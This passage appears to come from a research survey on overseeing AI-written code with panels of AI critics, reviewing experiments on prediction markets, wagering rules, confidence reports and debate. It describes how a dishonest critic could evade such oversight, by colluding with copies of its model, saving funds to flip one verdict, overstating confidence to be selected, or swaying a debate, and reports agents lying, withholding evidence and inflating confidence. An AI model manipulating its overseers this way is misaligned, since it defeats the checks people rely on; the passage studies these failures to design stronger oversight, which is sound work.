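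The overseer needs to know where each critic came from. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to an identifiable human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal. This reveals common ownership but not common training. Kim and colleagues found a Google model and a model from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection.

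### Agreement without coordination

None of these measurements shows that judges coordinate. The studies gave the judges no stake in the verdict, and shared training or a shared misreading of the instructions could produce the same correlations. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models made nearly all the same confident errors as a decision model, which is a different kind of judge. The study lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top grades, but its data could not show which were responsible.

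Favouritism can also arise without collusion. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A judge that would have made the same mistake is likely to find it convincing. If one model writes code and a similar model reviews it, an overseer should expect lenient reviews even when both are honest.

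A low correlation on routine items does not rule out collusion, because critics may coordinate only on the few changes that matter to them. A better test would vary what the critics stand to gain while keeping the code the same, for example by telling them in some trials that their own model wrote it and in others that a rival did. Shared blind spots should affect both kinds of trial equally, whereas critics acting on a common interest should be more lenient when told that their own model wrote the code. The test could miss collusion among critics that recognise their own model's code whatever the overseer tells them.

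## Experiments with language models as market traders

A market corrects a false price only if some trader notices the error, wants to profit from it and has money to bet. The students in laboratory markets mostly met these conditions, but language models might not, since they may misread the other traders' bets or trade without trying to avoid losses.

### Ten copies of one model, some of them adversaries

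In June 2026, Begin and colleagues reported an experiment in which some of the ten agents in their LMSR market tried to mislead it. All ten were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In each trial, they traded on 50 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests for common misconceptions. The researchers prompted honest agents to identify the right answer and bet on it, and adversaries to identify it and bet against it.

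Begin and colleagues also had the same mixes of agents debate the questions. Each agent answered with its reasons, read the others' answers, and answered again.

| Honest agents and adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

A single copy answering alone scored 70.2%, so an overseer facing one adversary in ten would have done about as well by asking one model instead of using the market. It is unclear how much harm that adversary did, because the paper also gives 67.6% as the result for ten honest traders, and two other runs with ten honest traders scored 68.0% and 70.4%.

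The first row applies to an overseer who suspects one critic, and debate did better there. The market had an advantage only when most of the participants were adversaries, which could happen if several critics were copies of one model with a shared aim.

Nine adversaries did less damage than one might expect, probably because the small model often failed to follow its instructions. A model that is right 70% of the time should be right 30% of the time if it always backs the opposite answer, but even the debates scored 44%. The honest agents' errors had a correlation of about 0.70 with each other and −0.33 with the adversaries' errors, whereas perfect reversal would have given about −0.70.

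Adversaries that bet against the truth lost money over the 50 questions, and so lost influence, which further protected the market. The LMSR's prices offered much less protection on any single question. With b = 100, lowering the price of the right answer to 0.50 costs $26 if it starts at 0.65, $59 if it starts at 0.90, and never more than $69. Each adversary started with $100, so any one of them could afford to overturn even a near-certain consensus once. The accuracy figures are averages over all 50 questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the market would resist a manipulator that saves its money for a single verdict.

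### Adversaries that decline to trade

Begin and colleagues argue that the LMSR deters adversaries because betting against a strong consensus is expensive. To test this, they added a rule that cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the price of the right answer was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.65, the rule cancelled about 45% of the adversaries' bets. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight adversaries and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine.

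The term "self-deterrence" overstates the model's role. The software cancelled the bets, while the model received the same prompt as before and never weighed the cost. The experiment therefore shows how the market performs if adversaries give up when the consensus is against them, but not whether they would give up. An adversary that wanted to keep its money for later questions might well do so, but a critic that wants one code change approved and has no other use for its funds would keep trading.

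Another odd result is that a market with eight adversaries was more accurate than one with ten honest agents. Some of the difference may be noise, since the same model alone scored 76.4% in another of the paper's tests. The rule may also have helped, because it cancelled adversaries' bets when the market favoured the right answer and allowed them when it favoured the wrong one. If the software took the right answer from the answer key, the rule protected only correct prices. A real adversary would have to judge for itself which answer was true, and this model was wrong about 30% of the time.

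### Why ten copies were no better than one

With an error correlation of 0.70, ten honest agents provide only about 1.4 effective votes. Begin and colleagues tried markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%.

They trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns to favour whichever of two answers people or another model preferred. Their evidence comes from 2024 models whose developers published versions from before and after this step.

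| Model | Error correlation before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

The smaller Tülu model is the most convincing case because its errors became far more alike after preference training, though its accuracy rose by only two points. The larger Tülu model became much more accurate, which could itself change the correlation. Princeton's model was close to guessing before preference training, and guesses are uncorrelated.

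However, these figures compare copies of the same model. Copies that always give the same answer make the same errors, so a high correlation partly means that the model has become more consistent. Making Llama's output more random lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed its accuracy. The before-and-after comparisons therefore do not show that preference training makes models from different companies more alike.

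Mixing model families lowered the correlation. Begin and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GLM-4 9B, all from 2024. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Combining Llama and Qwen raised the effective number of votes from 1.4 to about 2.3. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a gain within the margin of error.

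The betting rule limits what the experiment can show about markets. The model chose an answer and stated its confidence, and a formula then set the bet as a share of the agent's wealth equal to the gap between that confidence and the price. An agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would spend $45 at a price of 0.50, which raises the price to 0.68. To maximise its expected profit, it should have spent everything and raised the price to 0.82. The formula can also make an agent spend too much. An agent with $1,000 and a confidence of 0.90 would raise the price from 0.60 to 0.98, well above its own estimate. The models nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, so their bets were large even when they were wrong.

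No agent could bluff, hold back or save its money for a later question either. A stronger model that chose its own trades might be better at both correcting and distorting prices.

### Working out what the other traders know

All of Begin's agents saw the same question and had no private evidence. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the economist Spyros Galanis gave each of three traders different evidence and let the models choose their own trades in an LMSR. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. The twelve teams used eight models: GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 2024, and GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B from 2025.

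The traders bet on whether a company's profits would pass a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the rules of each market were known to everyone in it. There were four levels of difficulty:

- *Easy*: the answer is yes if at least two facts are yes. Each trader sees one fact, and all three are yes.
- *Medium*: the answer is yes only if all three facts are yes. The third trader sees a no, so it knows the answer immediately.
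- *Hard*: the question is the same, but all three facts are yes. Each trader has to infer the other two facts from the others' trades.
- *Very Hard*: the answer is yes if exactly two facts are yes. Each trader sees the two facts that the others are missing between them, and all three facts are yes, so the answer is no.

All four questions are separable, so fully rational traders should reach the right price at every level. The median market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1 at the two easier levels, 0.73 at Hard and 0.5 at Very Hard.

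The Very Hard level is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The first trader sees that the second and third facts are yes, so the answer depends on the first fact and the trader sets the price at 0.50. If both facts had been no, the first trader would have set the price at 0, so the others learn that at least one of them is yes. The second trader sees the first and third facts and also arrives at 0.50. If the third fact had been no, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader should therefore conclude that the third fact is yes, which makes all three yes, and lower the price to 0. Most of the models failed to draw this inference from the unchanged price.

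This matters for manipulation because a trader may need the other traders' evidence to recognise a false price. Suppose a manipulator joins the Hard market. The first trader sees a yes and sets the price at 0.25, the chance that the other two facts are also yes. The second sees a yes and raises the price to 0.50. The manipulator pushes it back to 0.25. If the third trader also sees a yes and has followed the earlier trades, it can infer that all three facts are yes, so it raises the price to 1 regardless of what the manipulator did. But if it considers only its own yes, it also estimates the probability at 0.25, so it has no reason to correct the manipulated price.

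Galanis did not include manipulators, so the experiment does not measure how often this would happen. The traders' earnings are not encouraging, though, because correcting prices pays for itself only if the traders are good enough to profit from it. On average they lost £46 per market, whereas traders who reasoned correctly would have gained £25. Of the eight models, only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit.

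### Starting prices and guarded messages

Galanis started the markets at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which resembles manipulating the price before anyone trades. The starting price had no detectable effect on the average final error. A few markets with enormous errors made that test imprecise, but the starting price had no apparent effect on the median error either. The exception was the Very Hard level, where the worst markets ended further from the truth when they had started nearer to it.

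A false starting price is also easier to resist than a false trade, because it reflects no trader's evidence and traders can ignore it.

In half of the markets, traders could post public comments as well as private notes that only they would see later. Allowing comments did not make prices more accurate. The notes averaged 84 words and the comments 40. Because a short comment is not necessarily evasive, Gemini 3 Flash was used to classify whether each comment revealed the trader's evidence, withheld it or lied about it. Traders withheld evidence or lied more at the harder levels. They also did so more in a second wave of 1,728 markets, where the prompt described the first wave's results, including that comments had not affected accuracy.

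The prompts asked the agents to maximise their earnings and did not tell them to deceive anyone. But the agents do not seem to have planned their deception across rounds. They were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew that the market would last nine rounds and the trader in round 6 would trade again. The first two traders did not become more open on their own last turns, when honesty would have cost them nothing. (The third trader always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so some of the pattern may be peculiar to that position.)

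This is mildly reassuring about the bluffs in Chen and colleagues' theory, which depend on planning ahead. It is less reassuring for an overseer who hopes critics will explain their trades to one another, because many of these agents kept their evidence to themselves even though they had no outside interest in the verdict.

### What stronger models changed

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released earlier that year. The table gives the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth, within 0.1 of 0.5, or more than 0.9 from the truth.

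| Level | Right, January → April | Near 0.5, January → April | Confidently wrong, January → April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% → 81% | 4% → 0% | 6% → 0% |
| Medium | 69% → 100% | 5% → 0% | 15% → 0% |
| Hard | 44% → 51% | 8% → 8% | 26% → 19% |
| Very Hard | 19% → 17% | 38% → 66% | 30% → 10% |

At the Very Hard level, the stronger models were right no more often than the weaker ones, but they were confidently wrong much less often. As in the student markets, a price stuck near 0.5 does little harm if the system sends uncertain cases to a person, but it helps a manipulator get a change through if the system blocks changes only at 0.65 or above.

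Stronger models correct prices well when each of them knows the right value. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the asset's fair value as models replaced more of the random traders. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (2025) left the smallest error and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) left the largest, because Claude placed smaller orders in response to the same mispricing. A more capable critic could therefore be a weaker defence against manipulation if it is also more cautious.

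A panel whose critics all read the whole code change is closer to this experiment than to the Very Hard level. Each critic can compare the price with its own estimate without having to infer what the others saw, although this helps only if their estimates are not all wrong at the same time.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a betting pool where those who backed the winning outcome split all the money. Three agents received readings of the same hidden bit. One agent's reading was always right, and the others' were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent had nearly all the money.

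Compounding explains why the money became so concentrated. If agents divide their bets in proportion to their beliefs, the wealth of the agent with perfect readings typically grows by a factor of 1.38 per round relative to the agent with 10% errors, or about 440,000 over 40 rounds. An overseer wants this concentration as long as the richest agent stays honest. If that agent misreports on the 41st question, no other agent has enough money to oppose it. Qian's pool contained no manipulator, and the right answer was revealed after every round, which is usually not possible for an overseer.

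Stronger traders might also collude. Traders with an information advantage can earn more if all of them trade less than they would in competition. In the standard theory, this lasts only if each is ready to punish a rival that trades more. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tested this with several models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. When the experiment forced one trader to deviate, no model punished it unless instructed to. Only GPT-5.5 traded as the theory predicts for competitors. This is good evidence against collusion enforced by punishment, but copies of a model that share an aim would not need punishment to collude.

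### Stakes as a measure of confidence

Critics can bet separately on their own judgements instead of trading at a shared price. Todasco (2025) piloted this in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* with Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, as available in late 2025. These models predicted whether six other models had answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. They only made predictions in half of the runs, and also bet on them in the other half. When betting, they started with a million units of an invented currency, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction, and won or lost the amount staked.

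Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089, with nine runs of each kind). Predictions with larger stakes were right more often. Those with stakes of up to 1,000 units were right 74% of the time, compared with 89% for stakes between 10,000 and 40,000. Of the 170 predictions with stakes above 40,000, 168 were right.

Much of this may come from knowing which models were strong. Four of the six answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always betting on the strong four and against the weak two would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the predictors were. The predictors started with only short descriptions of the models, but they saw the results after each of the first three rounds, and by the fourth they were right 87% of the time when they bet.

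The payment rule did not reward honest stakes either. With even odds and a limited budget, a model maximizes its expected balance by staking the maximum on its surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest. The models varied their stakes with their confidence anyway, which makes the stakes useful when every critic is honest. But a manipulator could appear confident in a false judgement by staking the maximum on it. Three of the runs also slightly exceeded their budgets, so an overseer should enforce any limit in software.

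Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed a payment rule that does reward honest stakes, and used the stakes as weights in the combined forecast. A critic that stakes w receives

w × (its own score − a baseline score from the other critics − c·w),

where c is a constant chosen by the overseer. The scores come from a proper scoring rule, so honest prediction is best whatever the stake. The best stake is the critic's expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c. A critic that expects to do no better than the baseline should stake nothing, and so has no influence.

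These results assume that critics care only about the payment. A critic with an outside interest can buy extra weight, though the last term makes the cost grow with the square of the stake. But if the baseline is the other critics' average score, critics that expect to agree closely will stake very little. A manipulator could then buy most of the weight with a small stake, at almost no cost, on the items where the honest critics agree and a median would have protected the verdict. The overseer could prevent this by capping each critic's share of the total weight, although a tight cap brings the rule closer to a simple average.

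## Experiments with language models that report confidence or argue

Most panels of AI critics combine judgments without bets. An overseer may give more weight to critics that report more confidence, or let the critics read and answer one another before they settle on a verdict. Both designs can improve on a plain vote when every critic is honest, but a dishonest critic can overstate its confidence or mislead the others during the discussion.

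### When confidence decides whose judgement counts

Suppose the overseer has time to follow up only two of the critics' findings and picks the two with the highest stated confidence. A critic that gains from being picked has a reason to overstate its confidence, even if the overseer also rewards it under a proper scoring rule.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when this pays. Under a Brier score with weight η, a critic that believes q and reports q + d lowers its expected score by exactly ηd². Being picked brings a fixed benefit b. If the overstatement lifts the critic over the cutoff, its net gain is

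b − ηd²,

so exaggeration pays whenever b is greater than ηd². As in an LMSR, small distortions are cheap. If η is 1 and the critic is 0.05 short of the cutoff, any benefit above 0.0025 is enough.

Giving the score more weight narrows the range in which the critic benefits from exaggerating but never eliminates it. The critic will overstate by up to √(b/η), where b is the benefit and η is the weight. If the benefit is 1, the overseer needs a weight of 400 to limit the overstatement to 0.05.

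Zhou and colleagues tested language models on 200 web-search questions. Six agents (two each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) estimated how likely their material was to be relevant, and the system selected two of the agents. The researchers kept each agent's material and initial confidence estimate fixed, then asked for a final estimate under different payment rules.

| What the agent would earn | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
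|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| A benefit if selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The benefit and the weight were both 1 in this experiment. By the formula, any overstatement that won a place was profitable, so the Brier score should not have deterred an agent that calculated its payoffs. About half of the agents still held back, perhaps because they had not worked out the payoffs or were reluctant to exaggerate. In a second test, the researchers kept the same payment rule but gave the agents a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report without marking the best one. With the calculator, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. A proper score may therefore restrain a weak critic more than one that can calculate its own advantage.

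*The Confidence Game* (2026) found similar behaviour in a repeated game where an agent reports its confidence and a user decides whether to delegate the task. The user sees the outcome of each task she delegates, so she can learn whether the agent is honest. The language model still severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. An agent in this game can also hide its weaknesses by reporting low confidence, because the user then does the task herself and learns nothing about the agent.

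### Cancelling the benefit of being chosen

The most direct fix is to deduct the benefit from the expert's payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever he gains when she rents the hall, his total payoff is just the score, so honesty is his best strategy. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

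The mayor has to know what the forecaster gains. If she knows each of his possible benefits only to within δ, he can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if she always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. The square root in the threshold formula magnifies small gains, so with a Brier weight of 1, an uncancelled benefit of 0.05 makes any overstatement up to 0.22 profitable.

Boutilier also considers keeping the threshold secret, which weakens the incentive but does not remove it, since the expert can still guess. The decision can also be randomised, so that a slightly higher report only slightly raises the chance of the outcome the expert wants, but the decision maker must then sometimes choose the option that looks worse. Cancelling benefits is more expensive in a market, because the operator's subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts.

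### Charging for the harm to others

Zhou and colleagues add a second fix, which subtracts from each selected agent's score what the others lose by its selection. Suppose only one critic can be selected, critic A estimates a 0.60 probability that its finding is right, and its rival reports 0.65. To be selected, A has to overstate its probability by slightly more than 0.05. The rule adds 1 to A's score if its finding proves right, an expected gain of 0.60, and subtracts 0.65, the value the rival would have contributed. Displacing the rival therefore lowers A's expected score by 0.05, in addition to the Brier loss of 0.0025 from overstating.

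The charge helps when the overseer has misjudged the benefit. If the overseer cancels 0.05 too little of it, A gains 0.0475 by exaggerating under the first repair alone, but loses 0.0025 once the charge is added. The charge grows in proportion to the gap between the two critics, whereas the Brier loss grows with the square of that gap and is almost zero when the gap is small.

Both the credit and the score require someone to find out which findings were right. Zhou and colleagues reduce this work with random audits. The overseer audits each agent with probability ε and divides the payments that depend on the audit by ε, which keeps their average the same. The overseer must choose whom to audit independently of the reports and include agents that were not selected, so that a critic can't avoid a check by steering the selection. However, random audits make payments erratic. At an audit rate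 of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times that of full audits on the search task and 30 times on a second task, and the system audited nobody in more than half of the cases.

With the calculator, the repairs worked well:

| Payment rule | Crossed the cutoff | Selection identical to the honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier score, benefit cancelled | 2.1% | 92.5% |
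| The same, plus the charge and the credit | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The more elaborate rule reproduced the honest selection less often because the models picked the report with the highest payoff less reliably (87% of the time, compared with 94%). The test was fairly easy because the calculator worked out payoffs from the agent's own belief. Under either repair, the honest report therefore had the highest payoff in the list, and the agent mainly had to find it. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether models report honestly when given only a description of the repaired rule.

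They also tested what happens when the overseer assumes the wrong benefit, using software that always chose the most profitable report. When the true benefit was 5% higher or lower than the overseer assumed, the selection matched the honest one about 15% of the time under the first repair and 46.5% of the time with the charge added. Both methods had matched it every time when the assumed benefit was exactly right.

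An overseer can therefore use these repairs only for benefits that it hands out itself, such as computing time, influence or a place on the next panel. Zhou and colleagues say that their method does not cover collusion or outside benefits, such as whatever the fifth critic gains from an approval.

A cruder remedy, which requires no knowledge of anyone's interests, is to have each agent judge the others' answers itself rather than rely on their stated confidence. Lee and colleagues had every agent score the answers it received, discard up to three that it rated below its own, and revise its answer using the rest. On 30 commonsense questions, with one adversary among seven agents, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. Under a method that relied on stated confidence, it fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. This defence depends on the agents' judgement, and an overconfident agent may discard the correct answers.

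### One dishonest member in a debate

Agents that revise their answers after reading one another's arguments can correct mistakes but also adopt new ones. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured both effects. Three agents answered a question separately, then revised their answers over several rounds, each time after reading the others' latest responses. In some panels, one agent had instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

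The main test used 262 hard mathematics problems and Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B. It compared panels of three Llama copies with panels in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy. The table shows results only for the Llama agents.

| Third member of the panel | Answers changed in the first revision | Share of those changes that ended wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
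| Honest outsider | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Adversarial outsider | 44% | 90% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues call the third column the *harmful-revision rate*. The name is a little misleading, because the rate includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The rate also doesn't measure how often agents change their answers. It is almost the same for the first and last panels, even though the adversary halved the final accuracy. With three Llamas, 11% of all first-round opportunities to revise led to a change to a wrong answer, compared with 40% when the outsider was adversarial.

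The paper's advice on whether to add an outsider of unknown intent depends on the measure used. Nilayam and colleagues calculate that an outsider lowers the expected harmful-revision rate unless the chance that it is adversarial exceeds 98%. But an honest outsider raises final accuracy by 29 points and an adversarial one lowers it by 20, so by that measure the outsider is worth adding only if the chance that it is adversarial is below 59%. For a panel of very small models on grade-school arithmetic, the break-even chance is 76.5% by the paper's measure and about 34% by final accuracy. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, was much harder to mislead. An adversarial outsider lowered its final accuracy on the hard problems by only 0.3 points, while an honest one raised it by 6.6.

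How elaborate the adversary's argument was had no consistent effect on GPT-4.1 in a test of four levels of elaborateness, with 100 problems at each level. Having a member that stuck to a wrong answer seems to have mattered more than the quality of its reasons. A skilful argument could matter more when agents judge whether a piece of code is safe, because an agent can check a mathematical answer by reworking the problem but may have no such check on a subtle argument about code.

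### When the adversary is already on the panel

If an overseer already suspects one member of a panel, replacing another member with an honest outsider might protect the rest. Nilayam and colleagues tested this on a panel of three copies of a model, one of them adversarial, by replacing one of the two honest copies with gpt-oss-120b. They measured the damage with the *flip rate*. Among the problems that every honest agent got right at the start, this is the share on which at least one of them ended with a wrong answer.

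| Model and task | Three honest copies | Two honest copies and an adversary | One honest copy, an honest outsider and an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In the first row, the adversary more than doubled the flip rate, but the harmful-revision rate barely changed, going from 89% to 87%. Nearly all of the Llama agents' changes already ended in wrong answers, so that rate could not rise much.

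The outsider's benefit is probably smaller than it appears in the last column. The honest agents in that column include the outsider, which may be better than Llama at keeping a right answer. The problems also differ, because that column covers only those that both Llama and the outsider solved at the start. A fairer test would follow the same Llama agent on the same problems in both panels.

An adversary can change individual answers without changing final accuracy. On the hard mathematics problems, honest GPT-4.1 agents finished with 1,173 correct answers whether or not a third copy was adversarial. But 78 answers were correct only in the honest panel, and a different 78 were correct only in the panel with the adversary. Nilayam and colleagues found that the adversary sometimes kept agents from correcting a mistake and sometimes kept them from abandoning a right answer. Some of these differences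 may also be due to chance, because two runs of the same honest panel would not agree on every problem. Still, an overseer that compared only the totals would see no effect, even if the adversary had changed the one verdict it wanted to change.

### Sealed reports or open discussion

When reports are sealed, no critic sees the others' views before reporting, so the fifth critic can affect the signal only through its own report. In a discussion, it can also try to influence the other four in every round.

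Suppose four honest critics start at 0.70, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.80, while a fifth reports 0.50 in every round. In each round, every honest critic adopts the average of all five reports. The panel's mean starts at 0.694, falls to 0.655 after one round and reaches 0.624 after two, which is below the blocking threshold of 0.65. The median, which would have been 0.72 with sealed reports, stays above the threshold for one round longer, then also drops to 0.624. Real critics would not just average, but the Llama agents drifted in much the same way. With an adversarial outsider, their accuracy fell from 44% to 34%, then 24%, then 22%.

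Two theories differ on whether debate among honest agents improves on a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a model by Choi and co-authors in which agents influence one another symmetrically. Each round is then as likely to lose right answers as to gain them, so on average debate does no better than a vote. Hu and co-authors show that debate can beat a majority vote if at least one of the first answers clearly fits the truth better than any alternative. A manipulator breaks the symmetry in Choi and co-authors' model because it influences the other agents without being influenced in return.

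*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs most directly. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about a scientific or technical topic, and a panel of judges decided which claim was true. The researchers gave about half the judges a true general belief about the topic and the rest a false one, so accuracy started close to 50%. In the basic version, all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

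| How the judges decided after the debate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sealed votes, weighted by stated confidence | 55.3% |
| Sealed votes, simple majority | 53.8% |
| Discussion, then individual verdicts | 50.0% |
| Discussion until they agreed | 44.0% |

Requiring agreement was clearly worse than the other three methods. Weighting by confidence did slightly better than a simple vote, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the gap between a simple vote and free discussion. However, none of these judges had a reason to exaggerate.

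The judges tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. After a free discussion, 25% of judges in the minority had changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Judges who alone held the right answer gave it up more often (26%) than judges who alone held the wrong one (18%).

Mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models did better. Discussion raised the judges' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority now gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. But Carro and colleagues did not try sealed voting in the mixed panels, so a simple vote might have done as well. Discussion did not help human judges, whose accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

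Discussion can also remove the disagreement an overseer could use to decide where to look. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate eliminated it. The researchers replaced one judge's vote with the result of an automatic check that ran the code. Before debate, this changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 cases, and every change was a correction. After one, two or three rounds, it changed none. The eight cases involved only two pieces of work, so they are weak evidence of how often such a check would help, but they show that a reliable vote has no effect once everyone else agrees.

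Correcting the verdict after the debate is hard. The same paper cites an experiment by He and co-authors in which a language model read the whole debate and could overrule the majority, but only 43% of its reversals were right. A record of the first answers is more useful. *Free-MAD* (2025) points out that a majority vote on those answers can be correct even when the debate ends in the wrong one.

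Lee and colleagues put four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model in any of these experiments, on a panel with three adversaries and gave them problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The honest copies solved every problem when working alone, so a sealed majority vote would have been right every time. Six rounds of exchange lowered the honest majority's accuracy to 10% under the method that relied on stated confidence, and to 93% when the agents scored one another's answers themselves.

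Discussion helped most when it brought in something the panel lacked, as when an honest outsider corrected the Llama agents. An overseer could keep some of that benefit by letting discussion move the verdict only away from approval. It would collect sealed reports first and block the code change if they recommend blocking it, whatever the critics say afterwards. If the sealed reports favour approval but discussion turns up a specific flaw, the overseer would send the change to a person. The fifth critic then could not talk the others into approving flawed code, although a critic that wanted to delay sound code could still raise false alarms.

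## Scoring critics when the truth is never observed

Proper scoring rules and ordinary prediction markets both need someone to find out what was true. A prediction market on an election, for example, pays out according to the official count. AI oversight often has no equivalent. If the system blocks a code change, nobody runs the code, and a flaw in an approved change can stay hidden for years. An overseer who usually can't find out the truth may check a random sample of changes, score the critics against one another, or score them against a judge's final opinion.

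### When the verdict hides the evidence

When forecasts guide a choice, only the chosen action produces an outcome to score. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a decision maker who always picks the action with the best forecast. They found that the decision maker can get a single expert to reveal the best action, but that no scoring rule makes honest forecasts optimal for traders in a market. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the negative result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* to every decision rule that can give some action zero probability.

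Their proof compares two traders who disagree only about an action that has no chance of being chosen. Both traders expect the same payment for any given report, because that action will never produce an outcome. A rule that strictly rewarded honesty would have to make each trader expect to earn more by reporting their own forecast than by reporting the other's, which is impossible if they expect the same payment for each report.

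The decision maker can fix this by giving every action some chance of being picked and dividing the score by that chance. Suppose the decision maker picks an action with probability d, and a forecast about that action would earn a score of s. The trader receives s/d if the action is picked and nothing otherwise, so the average payment is s whatever d is. In the earlier hiring example, the expert made developer B look worse so that the manager would hire A. Under this rule, influencing who gets hired would not change the expert's expected payment.

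But the manager has to be willing to occasionally hire the worse developer, which Chen, Kash and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". Chen, Kash and Ruberry consider asking a single expert to recommend an action instead, but an overseer who did this would lose the protection of a panel.

An overseer of code can randomise which changes are tested without randomising the verdicts. The system still blocks every change that the panel rejects, but the overseer thoroughly tests a random share of all changes, blocked or approved, in isolation. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that proper scoring rules keep their properties when each report has only some chance of being scored. The overseer can then score the critics without releasing flawed code, so the credibility problem disappears, provided that testing can reveal the flaw. If only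 real use would reveal it, the overseer must again release code that the panel considers dangerous.

Suppose the overseer pays each critic 100 times the difference between the Brier loss of a constant 0.50 forecast and the critic's own loss. The fifth critic believes there is a 0.74 probability that the code is flawed, and reports that number. Its loss is 0.068 if the code is flawed and 0.548 if it is sound, while the constant forecast's loss is 0.25 in both cases. The overseer pays only for changes it audits, and it divides each payment by the audit rate, as in Zhou and colleagues' audits.

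| Audit rate | Payment if audited and flawed | Payment if audited and sound | Average payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18 | −30 | 5.8 | 21 |
| 10% | +182 | −298 | 5.8 | 69 |
| 1% | +1,824 | −2,976 | 5.8 | 218 |

The critic's average payment is the same at every audit rate, so honesty remains the best strategy for a critic that cares only about that average. But the variance of the payment is more than 100 times higher at an audit rate of 1% than with full audits. To estimate the average payment with a standard error of 2 units, the overseer needs about 110 changes with full audits, 1,180 at 10% and 11,900 at 1%. Each case takes between 110 and 120 audits, so auditing less often spreads the work of finding out how good a critic is over more changes without reducing it.

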